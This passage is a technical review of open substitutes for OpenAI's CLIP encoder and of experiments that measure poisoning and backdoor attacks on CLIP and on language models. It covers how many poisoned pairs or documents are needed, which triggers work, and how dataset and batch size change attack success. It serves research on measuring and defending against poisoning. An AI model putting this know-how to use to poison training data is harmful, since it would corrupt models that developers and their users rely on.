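All scores are percentages. VTAB+ is the average zero-shot accuracy on 35 classification tests. For COCO retrieval, the encoder ranks a set of photographs by their similarity to a caption, and the score is the share of captions whose matching photograph is in the top five.

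The original and LAION ViT-L/14 encoders score nearly the same on classification, but the LAION encoder needed both 5.8 times as many pairs and 2.7 times as many samples to get that close. With 13 billion samples, training on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B gave 73.1% on ImageNet. Increasing the samples to 34 billion raised the LAION-400M result to 73.9%.

The fairer comparison is between original and retrained encoders that both used about 400 million image-text pairs and 13 billion samples seen during training. The retraining runs also had batch sizes of 33,000 to 38,000, close to OpenAI's.

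| Encoder | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 62.9 | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 67.1 | −1.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 72.8 | −2.8 |

The shortfall grows with the size of the network. The ViT-B/16 figure has a known flaw because, according to the OpenCLIP documentation, a bug kept the data from being shuffled properly for most of that run. But the pattern held when Cherti and colleagues repeated all three runs with larger batches, with differences of 0.0, −0.5 and −2.6. Testing only the smallest encoder would therefore suggest that LAION-400M is as good as OpenAI's data for ImageNet, which is wrong for the encoder that other systems use most.

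Chance can explain little of the largest gap, which is 2.8 percentage points for ViT-L/14. Two ViT-B/32 runs with identical settings scored 63.28% and 63.67%. Cherti and colleagues describe this as a variance of about 0.1. If they mean statistical variance, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points. Nobody repeated the ViT-L/14 run, but its scores would have to vary many times more between random seeds to produce the gap.

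In retrieval, LAION's encoder has the advantage, and it is much larger. The ViT-B/32 encoder trained on LAION-400M scores 61.9% on COCO, slightly above OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which does about 12 times as much computation per image-text pair. Test images that leaked into the training data could explain only a small part of the retrieval advantage. A search of LAION-400M found duplicates of 1.1% of the COCO images, which could add at most about one percentage point to the score.

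Cherti and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the vectors from the image networks, without the text networks. With all of ImageNet's training labels, the classifier on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached 84.4% and the one on the LAION-400M encoder 81.8%. This 2.6-point gap is nearly as large as the gap in zero-shot accuracy, so most of the difference seems to come from the image network, the part that multimodal language models take from CLIP. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, the LAION encoder scored slightly higher, at 88.0% against 87.1%.

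### How the two data sources scale

To describe how accuracy changes with computation, Cherti and colleagues fitted power laws of the form

E = βC^α

where E is the error rate, C is the total computation spent on training, and β and α are constants found from the data. They divided the range of C into intervals, kept the best encoder in each, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of E and C. The slope of that line is α. It is negative because more computation means fewer errors, and a value further from zero means faster improvement.

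If α is −0.11, ten times the computation multiplies the error rate by 10^−0.11, or 0.78, so a 40% error rate would fall to about 31%. If α is −0.16, the factor is 0.69 and the same error rate would fall to about 28%.

| Test | α, LAION | α, OpenAI | Errors left after 10× compute, LAION | Errors left after 10× compute, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 78% | 69% |
| ImageNet variants | −0.13 | −0.24 | 74% | 58% |
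| COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 83% | 89% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 65% | 79% |

The ImageNet variants are tests with the same kinds of objects but different pictures, such as sketches and artworks. OpenAI's encoders improve faster on classification, while LAION's improve faster on retrieval.

These exponents don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI's line uses three encoders that differ in network size but share one dataset and one number of samples, while the LAION line combines changes in all three quantities. A stricter comparison, fitted to the published accuracies of only the three LAION-400M encoders in the like-for-like table, gives an ImageNet exponent of about −0.12, against −0.16 for OpenAI's three. A change of 0.4 points in any one accuracy would move the result by less than 0.01. The difference in scaling on ImageNet therefore remains, though three points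 are few for fitting a curve.

Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the architectures were the same and the training recipes were nearly identical. They suggest that OpenAI's collection method suited ImageNet. This is plausible because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, which also supplied part of OpenAI's query list. They also suggest that LAION's filter made its data suitable for retrieval, since a retrieval test ranks pairs by the same similarity that the filter used.

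The curves predict accuracy well within a single data source. The LAION fit predicted 80.5% on ImageNet for a still larger network, ViT-G/14, after 34 billion samples. OpenCLIP's developers later trained one on LAION-2B for about 39 billion samples and measured 80.1%. A laboratory can therefore use small runs to estimate the accuracy of a larger run on the same data, but the OpenAI encoders follow a different curve.

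### OpenAI's selection rule without its encoder

MetaCLIP, the reconstruction of OpenAI's query method, partly tests these explanations because it uses no CLIP filter. Xu and colleagues trained encoders on its 400-million-pair version with OpenAI's recipe. On ImageNet, their ViT-B/32 reached 65.5%, their ViT-B/16 70.8% and their ViT-L/14 76.2%, which are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.7 points higher than OpenAI's encoders of the same sizes.

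With the same number of training pairs, MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14 beats the one trained on LAION-400M by more than three points on ImageNet. This supports selecting captions by query as a way to improve accuracy there. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of that rule, because Xu and colleagues also used different snapshots of the web, removed duplicates and discarded harmful images.

The retrieval results fit the proposed explanation less well. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's 2.5-billion-pair dataset scores 71.4% on COCO, while OpenAI's scores 60.0%. Both models processed about 12.8 billion samples in training, counting repeats. The larger dataset is probably not the main reason for the gap, because going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B at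 that number of samples raised the COCO score by less than a point. A CLIP filter is therefore not necessary for strong retrieval. OpenAI's encoder may be weak at retrieval because of something in OpenAI's data, such as the websites it came from, that none of the reconstructions has copied.

Measurements of the same weights also differ slightly between groups. Cherti and colleagues report a COCO score of 61.1% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, about a point higher than Nezhurina and colleagues do. The OpenCLIP developers measured its ImageNet accuracy at 75.5%, while OpenAI's paper reports 75.3%. Differences this small between a substitute and the original mean little unless the same group tested both.

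### Open datasets in 2025

Nezhurina and colleagues revisited the comparison with many more training runs. They used 15 network configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion samples, and tuned the batch size and learning rate for each run. Because the runs were short, few image-text pairs repeated. Repeated pairs improve an encoder less than new ones do, and in the 2022 study, an encoder that saw 34 billion samples of LAION-2B went through the dataset about 15 times.

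The three main datasets were DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN. The group could download only about 70% of the pairs listed for Re-LAION and DFN, which left 1.4 billion pairs in each, the same number as in its copy of DataComp. The equal sizes make the datasets easier to compare, though they are partly a result of dead links.

The group fitted curves of a more flexible form than the simple power law:

E(C) = A(C + B)^−α + E₀

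E₀ is the error rate that remains however much compute is added, for instance because some test images have wrong or ambiguous labels. B keeps the error rate finite when there is almost no training, since an untrained encoder still gets a few answers right by guessing. To check the curves, the group fitted them to the runs that used less compute and predicted the results of those that used more. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples of DataComp, the group predicted an accuracy of 79.6% (95% confidence interval 78.8% to 80.4%). DataComp's developers had measured 79.2%.

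DFN came out best on both ImageNet and COCO retrieval. DataComp beat Re-LAION on ImageNet, and the two were nearly equal on retrieval. The DFN result deserves some caution because its developers tuned their filtering network on ImageNet and COCO data, the same two tests used for the ranking. The DFN runs also stopped at 300 million samples, a tenth of the maximum for the other datasets.

OpenAI's three encoders again improved faster than the LAION ones on ImageNet and more slowly on retrieval. The newer study avoided heavy repetition, so repetition is unlikely to have caused the 2022 result. DataComp roughly matches OpenAI's data on ImageNet and does clearly better on retrieval. Better retrieval is an advantage for someone who wants a good encoder, but it is another difference from OpenAI's encoder for someone who wants a stand-in. None of the three datasets reproduces the original's combination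 of strong classification and weak retrieval.

Nezhurina and colleagues also compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a Google method that trains the text network both to match captions with images and to write an image's caption word by word. MaMMUT did worse than CLIP with little computation but better with more, and their curves crossed at a similar point on all three datasets. The group then trained a ViT-L/14 version, openMaMMUT, on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp. It reached 80.3% on ImageNet, below the 82% predicted from MaMMUT's curve for training without repeated pairs.

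| ViT-L/14 encoder | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | private | 75.5 | 69.8 | 60.0 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-2B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion pairs | 79.2 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| DataComp | DataComp | 79.2 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| openMaMMUT | DataComp | 80.3 | 73.8 | 71.2 |

Since at least 2025, researchers have had openly trained encoders that are several points more accurate than OpenAI's, so accuracy is no longer the obstacle to replacing the original. But higher accuracy does not make an encoder a closer substitute. OpenMaMMUT differs from OpenAI's encoder in both training objective and data, so an experiment that uses it instead changes both at once.

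In the study, encoders trained on the same DataComp pairs were about as accurate with SigLIP's yes-or-no loss as with CLIP's loss at each level of computation. The higher scores of Google's own SigLIP encoders are therefore probably due more to the private WebLI data and longer training than to the loss. Training a substitute for a SigLIP encoder with the wrong loss might do little harm to its ImageNet accuracy, but this result doesn't show how poisoned pairs affect an encoder under each loss.

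### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

A distribution shift is a change in the kind of images an encoder has to classify, for example from photographs to sketches. CLIP attracted attention partly because its accuracy fell less under such shifts than that of earlier image classifiers. On ImageNetV2, a new set of test images collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's, most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP encoders lose about 6.

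Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally do better on the shifted tests too, so comparing raw scores would confuse accuracy with robustness. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness to remove that effect. They plot many ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with ImageNet accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the shifted test on the other, and fit a curve β through them. The effective robustness of an encoder f is

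ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

If ordinary classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, an encoder that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 in the table above have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, and so almost the same baseline. Their ImageNetV2 scores differ by 2.1 points, nearly all of which is a difference in effective robustness. OpenAI's encoder also has the smallest drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 of the five, although more accurate models usually drop less. The LAION-2B encoder therefore nearly matches OpenAI's ImageNet accuracy without fully reproducing its effective robustness.

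Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against size as the cause.

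To test the role of captions, the group needed images with both a caption and a class label. They built ImageNet-Captions by tracing ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and retrieving the original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million images, and for 94% of those the text contains the class name. The group then trained two ResNet-50s on the same images, one with CLIP's loss on the captions and the other as an ordinary classifier on the labels.

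The encoder trained on captions was about as robust as ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, so learning from language did not by itself produce CLIP's robustness advantage.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from training on YFCC. They trained a network on the 15 million images alone, using SimCLR, a method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then assigned ImageNet classes to images whose captions contained a class name, and trained the network further as a classifier. The resulting classifier, which used no language model, reached about the same accuracy as CLIP training. They conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied, unlabelled images.

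The experiments are small compared with CLIP. The best encoder trained on ImageNet-Captions gets only 31.5% on ImageNet, and applying the finding to an encoder that gets 75% assumes that the trend lines continue. The baseline may also make CLIP look more robust than it is, because it comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet images, which have an advantage on the ImageNet test but not on the others. This possible bias doesn't affect comparisons between two CLIP-style encoders. *OpenCLIP* reports that its YFCC encoder is about as robust as the full CLIP, which suggests that a small substitute can have similar robustness with less than half the accuracy.

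A later paper, *Interpreting CLIP*, builds on this finding. It treats differences in training data as the main reason encoders differ in robustness, and examines the vectors of 16 encoders trained on six datasets, including OpenAI's, to find out what the robust ones have learned.

### Six data sources and their mixtures

If the images determine robustness, it matters which public images a substitute learns from. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained ResNet-50 encoders with the OpenCLIP code on six sources separately:

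| Source | Pairs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr |
| LAION | 15 million | Common Crawl, random subset |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | stock photo site |
| CC12M | 12 million | web pages |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 selected Reddit forums |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia |

WIT stands here for a public Wikipedia dataset. Some papers use the same abbreviation for OpenAI's private data.

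For each source, the group trained encoders of different accuracy by varying the number of pairs and the training settings, then drew a trend line for each shifted test. All six sources gave nearly the same line on ImageNetV2, but the lines differed on the other tests. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the greatest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on artworks and other renditions. The carefully curated Wikipedia pairs did not consistently beat pairs with little filtering.

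Whether a substitute looks faithful therefore depends on the test. Sketches or ObjectNet would distinguish these six sources, but ImageNetV2 hardly would. This makes the 2.1-point difference on ImageNetV2 between OpenAI's encoder and the LAION-2B one more notable, though that difference comes from much larger networks.

An encoder trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION was less robust on each test than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source for that test. Changing the proportions moved the trend line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs doubled the amount of data but produced the same trend line as the equal mixture of 15 million.

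The group took one encoder trained on YFCC and another trained on LAION and averaged their classification scores for each image. The combined predictions fell on the same line as those of a single encoder trained on the mixture. The same held for all six sources together. A researcher considering a new mixture can therefore estimate its robustness from existing encoders, without training a new one.

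These results are relevant to OpenAI's data, which was also a mixture of a few websites and existing collections, in unknown proportions. Adding public sources to a substitute's training set won't necessarily bring the substitute closer to the original, and may move it further away. In principle, someone could search for a mixture that produces the same trend lines as OpenAI's encoders on several tests, using averaged predictions to save computation. Even a good match would not show what OpenAI trained on, because different mixtures can produce the same line.

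### Equal averages and unequal results

Cherti and colleagues published zero-shot results on eight further tests for the two ViT-L/14 encoders, OpenAI's and the one trained on LAION-2B. In this evaluation, OpenAI's encoder scored 75.5% on ImageNet and the LAION-2B encoder scored 75.3%.

| Test | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 77.8 | 92.7 |
| Textures | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 60.2 | 64.4 |
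| Traffic signs | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 54.1 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Places | 68.3 | 73.6 |
| House numbers | 58.5 | 40.8 |
| Average of the eight | 64.7 | 64.7 |

The two encoders' average scores agree to within 0.02 points, but their scores on a typical test differ by about 10 points. Someone who looked only at ImageNet and the average would think the LAION encoder was an almost perfect copy of the original.

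Not all of these gaps come from the data. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scores 76.1% on handwritten digits, as good as OpenAI's, so the low figure for LAION-2B is probably peculiar to that run. The results for car models are much more consistent. When both encoders are trained on 400 million pairs for 13 billion samples, the LAION encoder scores higher by 19.5 points for ViT-B/32, 19.0 for ViT-B/16 and 11.8 for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's encoders score higher on house numbers at all three sizes, though by only about a point for the smallest.

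The wording of the class descriptions also affects accuracy. In another evaluation by Cherti and colleagues, the LAION-2B encoder scored 46.3% on house numbers instead of 40.8%, presumably because that evaluation used different descriptions. An experimenter choosing a target class for an attack should therefore check that both encoders recognise that class about equally well under the same descriptions. Otherwise, a difference in attack success may only reflect a difference in ordinary accuracy.

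Training both encoders further on the same labelled images removes many of the gaps between them. After Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned the image networks on all eight tasks together, OpenAI's encoder reached 90.9% on car models and the LAION encoder reached 94.4%. On house numbers, both reached about 97%.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet's more than one million labelled training images had a less complete effect. It made the two encoders nearly equal on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where OpenAI's scored 87.9% and the LAION-2B encoder scored 87.3%. A gap of about 12 points remained on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. OpenAI's encoder scored 71.8% on that set, and the LAION-2B encoder scored 59.9%.

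## Measuring poisoning attacks on substitute training runs

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to measure poisoning attacks on CLIP-style encoders by training many of them on poisoned data. Later studies still use much of its set-up.

### The experiments of Carlini and Terzis

In the final version of the study, Carlini and Terzis trained substitute models from scratch on CC3M and YFCC15M, using a ResNet-50 image network. Training one encoder took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and about 600 on YFCC15M.

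In each targeted poisoning trial, the experimenters picked a random image and a random ImageNet class. They added training pairs that matched the image with captions about that class, trained the encoder, and checked whether zero-shot classification assigned the image to the class. They tried adding up to 512 such pairs.

Training on such a pair can reduce the loss by moving the image's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the image's. If only the caption's vector moves, the image may keep its correct class. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the image with varied captions, reasoning that training would more easily move one image vector than many caption vectors. This problem does not arise with an ordinary classifier because its labels are fixed.

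Attacks using three poisoned pairs among the three million in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time, and attacks using 15 among the 15 million in YFCC15M succeeded 20% of the time.

These results don't fit well with either of the simple rules about scale. The poison fraction was one in a million in both datasets, but the larger dataset, with 15 poisoned pairs, had half the success rate of the smaller one, with three. The rates should be equal if the fraction determines the outcome, and 15 pairs should work at least as well as three if the count does.

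The two datasets differ in caption quality as well as size. YFCC15M's text comes from Flickr users and is often less closely related to the picture than CC3M's cleaned captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) held size constant by training on one million pairs from each dataset. They planted backdoors triggered by a word or sentence in a search query. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to bring images of the attacker's class into the top results for more than 80% of triggered queries. On YFCC15M, it took 75 pairs for a trigger word and 250 for a trigger sentence. Yao and colleagues think that noisy captions make any association harder to learn, including a false one.

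Backdoors that use an image trigger need many more poisoned pairs than targeted poisoning does. In the CC3M runs, a backdoor with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, had a success rate of about 50%, while targeted poisoning of a single image succeeded in 40% of attempts with only 3 pairs. For a backdoor to work, the encoder has to learn to give a small patch, covering about half a percent of the picture, more weight than everything else in it. Neither attack reduced accuracy on ordinary images, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed either one.

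The first version of the study reported that attacks using two poisoned pairs in three million succeeded 60% of the time. That is a higher rate from fewer pairs, but the encoders had a smaller image network, and an attack counted as successful if the chosen class was among the encoder's five best guesses. A success rate can therefore mislead when it is quoted without its criterion.

### What 32 models leave uncertain

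If the 40% came from 13 successes across 32 encoders, each with one poisoned image, its 95% confidence interval would run from 24% to 59%. For the 20% on YFCC15M, with six successes in 32, the interval would run from 7% to 36%. The intervals overlap, and chance alone could just barely explain the difference between the two datasets.

Carlini and Terzis got more from each training run by poisoning several images at once, ten per encoder in the first version. At that rate, 32 encoders would supply 320 outcomes, but these would not be fully independent. A run that happens to learn one poisoned image easily may learn the others easily too. If M encoders carry k attacks each, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same encoder, the effective number of independent outcomes is

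n = Mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the outcomes of attacks in the same encoder are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the effective sample size n is 320 and the 95% margin around a 40% success rate is about 5 percentage points either way. With ρ = 0.2, n drops to 114 and the margin grows to 9 points. With ρ = 1, all ten attacks in an encoder succeed or fail together, so n is 32 and the margin is 17 points. Readers cannot work out ρ from the published averages.

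For backdoors, the success rate of any one encoder is precise, but another encoder trained with a different seed may have a quite different rate. The uncertainty of the average depends on the standard deviation s between encoders and is roughly s/√M, however many images the experimenter tests. Carlini and Terzis used 32 encoders for each backdoor configuration, and eight for some later comparisons. For an average success rate of 50%, the approximate 95% margins would be:

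| Spread between encoders | 32 encoders | 8 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10 points | ±4 points | ±8 points |
| s = 20 points | ±7 points | ±17 points |
| Half the encoders at 0%, half at 100% | ±18 points | ±42 points |

The 50% in the last row is an average across training runs. The attack works completely in half of them and not at all in the others. OpenAI trained the original encoder once, so for that encoder, a 50% chance of complete success is very different from a backdoor that reliably works on half of all images.

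Training 32 encoders takes about 3,200 GPU-hours on CC3M and 19,200 on YFCC15M. OpenAI trained one encoder for two weeks on 256 processors, or about 86,000 GPU-hours, so 32 runs of that size would take about 2.75 million. Those runs would fill one row of a results table, for a single poison count.

### The backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis first tried to get more information from each trial by recording the rank of the attacker's class among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This did not help much, because a few failures dominate the average. If nine attacks score 999 by putting the class first and the tenth scores 100, the mean drops to 909. Counting successes avoids this problem but requires many trials. Even with 32 encoders per data point, the error margins were too wide for firm comparisons. They had put ten targeted-image attacks into one run, but could not do the same with backdoors.

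They therefore switched to a measure they call the backdoor z-score. They put the trigger on many unrelated images and calculate how similar the resulting vectors are to one another. If the encoder has learned the backdoor, the trigger pulls these vectors together. The score compares their average similarity with that of ordinary images:

z = (mean similarity with trigger − mean similarity without trigger) / σ

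Here σ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images. Dividing by σ makes scores comparable across encoders. Suppose one encoder gives ordinary images a mean similarity of 0.1 with σ = 0.14, and another gives them a mean of 0.5 with σ = 0.1. If triggered images have a mean similarity of 0.8 in both, the scores are 5 and 3. The trigger has changed the first encoder's vectors more, although the raw similarity is the same.

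The formula in the paper divides by the variance, σ², but the text uses standard deviations, and the reported numbers match the text. In one encoder, with 0.01% of the data poisoned, triggered images have a mean similarity of 0.78 and ordinary images about 0.1. Carlini and Terzis describe this gap as five standard deviations, so σ is about 0.14. Dividing the gap of 0.68 by the variance would give a score of about 37, far above the values of up to about 6 quoted elsewhere in the paper. A reimplementation should therefore divide by the standard deviation.

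Carlini and Terzis justify the substitution by showing that the more similar two image vectors are, the more likely the encoder is to put the images in the same class. But the z-score measures only how close triggered images are to each other. It would still be high if they formed a tight group some distance from the description of the attacker's class. The z-score is therefore a good measure of whether the encoder has learned to react to the trigger, but a less direct measure of whether the attacker gets the intended result.

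The score also depends on the trigger. With 75 poisoned pairs in three million, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a score of 2.5, while a patch whose position varied during training gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, the patch with the varying position scored higher. Patches of 2 × 2 pixels had no effect, the attack began to work at 4 × 4, and patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear gain. A poison count reported as sufficient therefore applies to a particular trigger.

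### Varying the data and the network

Training on larger datasets was too expensive, so Carlini and Terzis studied the effect of dataset size by shrinking CC3M. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 75 or 300, varied the training set from 50,000 to three million pairs, and trained eight encoders for each setting.

| Training pairs | Fraction with 75 poisoned | Effect | Fraction with 300 poisoned | Effect |
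|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | strong | 0.6% | strong |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | about to weaken | 0.03% | strong |
| 2 million | 0.0038% | weaker | 0.015% | strong |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker | 0.01% | strong |

With 300 poisoned pairs, increasing the clean data sixtyfold caused no statistically significant loss of effect. Over this range, the number of poisoned pairs predicts the result better than their share of the dataset does. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the attack keeps working as the dataset grows, provided the poisoned pairs occur often enough.

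With 75 poisoned pairs, however, the effect weakened once the dataset exceeded one million pairs, so clean data can dilute a fixed number of poisoned pairs. The model may learn the backdoor fully only when the poisoned fraction of the dataset is above some critical value. If so, the 75-pair results put that value between about 0.004% and 0.0075%. With 300 poisoned pairs, the fraction would not fall that low until the dataset held between four and eight million pairs, just beyond the largest one tested. The flat 300-pair curve is therefore consistent both with an effect that depends only on the count and with a critical fraction that the experiment never reached. Runs on subsets of CC12M could help distinguish these explanations with much less compute than training on 400 million pairs.

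Larger encoders were easier to backdoor, whereas larger datasets had the opposite effect. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor an encoder with one million parameters. With five million parameters, z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs, and with 30 million they were always between 5.1 and 5.9. If there were eight runs at one million parameters, the lack of any success would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%, but the overall trend is hard to attribute to chance.

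The image network in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has about 300 million parameters, ten times as many as the largest network in this test. If the trend continues, the original would learn a backdoor more easily than the substitute did, which might offset some of the dilution from its larger dataset. The experiments varied network size and dataset size separately, so they do not show the combined effect.

### Extrapolating to 400 million pairs

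OpenAI's dataset is 133 times the size of CC3M. The two simple rules give very different predictions for the number of poisoned pairs that would have the same effect on it:

| Result on CC3M | If the fraction must stay constant | If the count must stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, 40% success for one image | 400 pairs | 3 pairs |
| 300 pairs, 50% success for a backdoor | 40,000 pairs | 300 pairs |

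There are also possibilities in between. If the required count n grows with dataset size N as

n = 300 × (N / 3 million)^γ

then γ = 0 means a constant count and γ = 1 a constant fraction. With γ = 0.5, a backdoor in 400 million pairs would need about 3,500 poisoned pairs. The 75-pair results argue against γ being exactly zero, but without knowing where the 300-pair curve starts to fall, nobody can estimate γ from these experiments. The backdoor measurements stop at three million pairs for the scale test and 15 million for the study as a whole, so they cannot settle which number applies to OpenAI's encoder.

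Batch size could also change the result, even in an experiment with the right dataset size. With a batch size of 1,024, one pass over CC3M takes about 2,930 batches, so 300 poisoned pairs put one in roughly every tenth batch. OpenAI's batches of 32,768 would divide 400 million pairs into about 12,200 batches. Three hundred poisoned pairs would then put one in every 41 batches, while 40,000, the same share as 300 in CC3M, would put three or four in each. Poisoned pairs in the same batch partly counteract each other, since the loss treats each one's caption as a wrong answer for the other's image.

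### A poisoned run on LAION-400M

Targeted poisoning has been tested once at the size of OpenAI's dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M for 32 passes with a batch size of 3,072. They chose ten target images and ten ImageNet classes, one for each target. For each target, they found 1,000 captions in the dataset that already mentioned the intended class and replaced the accompanying images with the target image. The trained model assigned six of the ten target images to the intended class.

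Each attack used 0.00025% of the data (1,000 out of 400 million). An appendix to the paper gives 0.000025%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

The same fraction of CC3M would be seven or eight pairs. Three pairs succeeded 40% of the time there, so a 60% success rate at this fraction is about what the constant-fraction rule would predict. If only the number of pairs mattered, four failures out of ten would be surprising with 1,000 pairs, which is more than 300 times the number that gave 40% success on CC3M. This suggests that dilution affects targeted poisoning too.

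This evidence is thin, however. Six successes in ten attacks give a 95% interval from 26% to 88% for the success rate, assuming that ten attacks in one encoder are independent. The network type also differed from the ResNets in the earlier study. Some captions that mention a class do not describe it well, though Carlini and Terzis used similar captions in part of their work. Most importantly, nobody tried fewer pairs at this scale. The run shows that 1,000 pairs can be enough, but the minimum might be much lower for some images.

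Ten further attacks on the same encoder aimed to make a safety filter label a harmless image as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Nine worked, again with 1,000 replaced images each. The filter flags any image whose vector is close enough to one of several listed concepts. Triggering it is probably easier than causing a zero-shot misclassification, which requires the attacker's class to score higher than 999 others.

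Together the attacks changed 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the data. Running them all at once made the experiment affordable, but the attacks were not tested separately. None of them was a backdoor attack.

### More recent tests on CLIP

Newer backdoor studies still mostly use small datasets. Huang and colleagues followed the set-up of Carlini and Terzis on CC3M and reported that evaluating eight backdoor attacks took 3,712 GPU-hours. Yao and colleagues used only one million pairs per run. For targeted poisoning, they selected 24 images and added 35 pairs for each. The attacks succeeded for 23 of the images on CC3M and 22 on YFCC15M. An older method succeeded for 15 and 16, respectively, so the wording of the poisoned captions can matter a good deal even on the same dataset.

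Yao and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poison fraction constant. Attack success rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters. The rise shows that a given fraction is not enough when it amounts to only a few pairs. The plateau is less informative because the poisoned and clean data grew together, and success would also level off in a large enough dataset if it depended on the fraction. To tell whether the number or the fraction matters, they would have had to hold the number of poisoned pairs constant while adding clean data, as Carlini and Terzis did.

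Two papers from the second half of 2026 use much higher fractions because they are mainly about defences. For several of its attacks, *GARD* (2026) adds 1,500 poisoned pairs to 500,000 pairs from CC3M (0.3%) and starts from OpenAI's released weights. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tests nine attacks on a CLIP with a ResNet-50, mainly on CC3M data, at 0.5%. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, those fractions would mean 1.2 million and 2 million poisoned pairs. A high success rate in these experiments is useful for testing a defence, but it is weak evidence of the smallest number of pairs that would have affected the original encoder, particularly when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning.

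### Poison counts in language models

The largest controlled experiments on the number and fraction of poisoned samples use language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each of 24 combinations of these settings with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

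Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

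This is strong evidence for a near-constant count, and it comes from much larger models and training sets than the CC3M test, although the amount of data varied about 43-fold rather than 60-fold. But model size and data grew together, as is usual in language-model training. At a fixed model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold, from half to double the usual amount. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may compensate for dilution. If so, the finding applies to models and datasets that grow together, and a network of fixed size might not be as easy to poison when trained on 133 times as much data.

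To test a wider range of poisoned fractions, the group resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Fractions from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. However, when a batch contained many poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior, so packing the samples into fewer batches wastes some of them. OpenAI's very large batches could have a similar effect on a poisoned CLIP run, although nobody has tested this.

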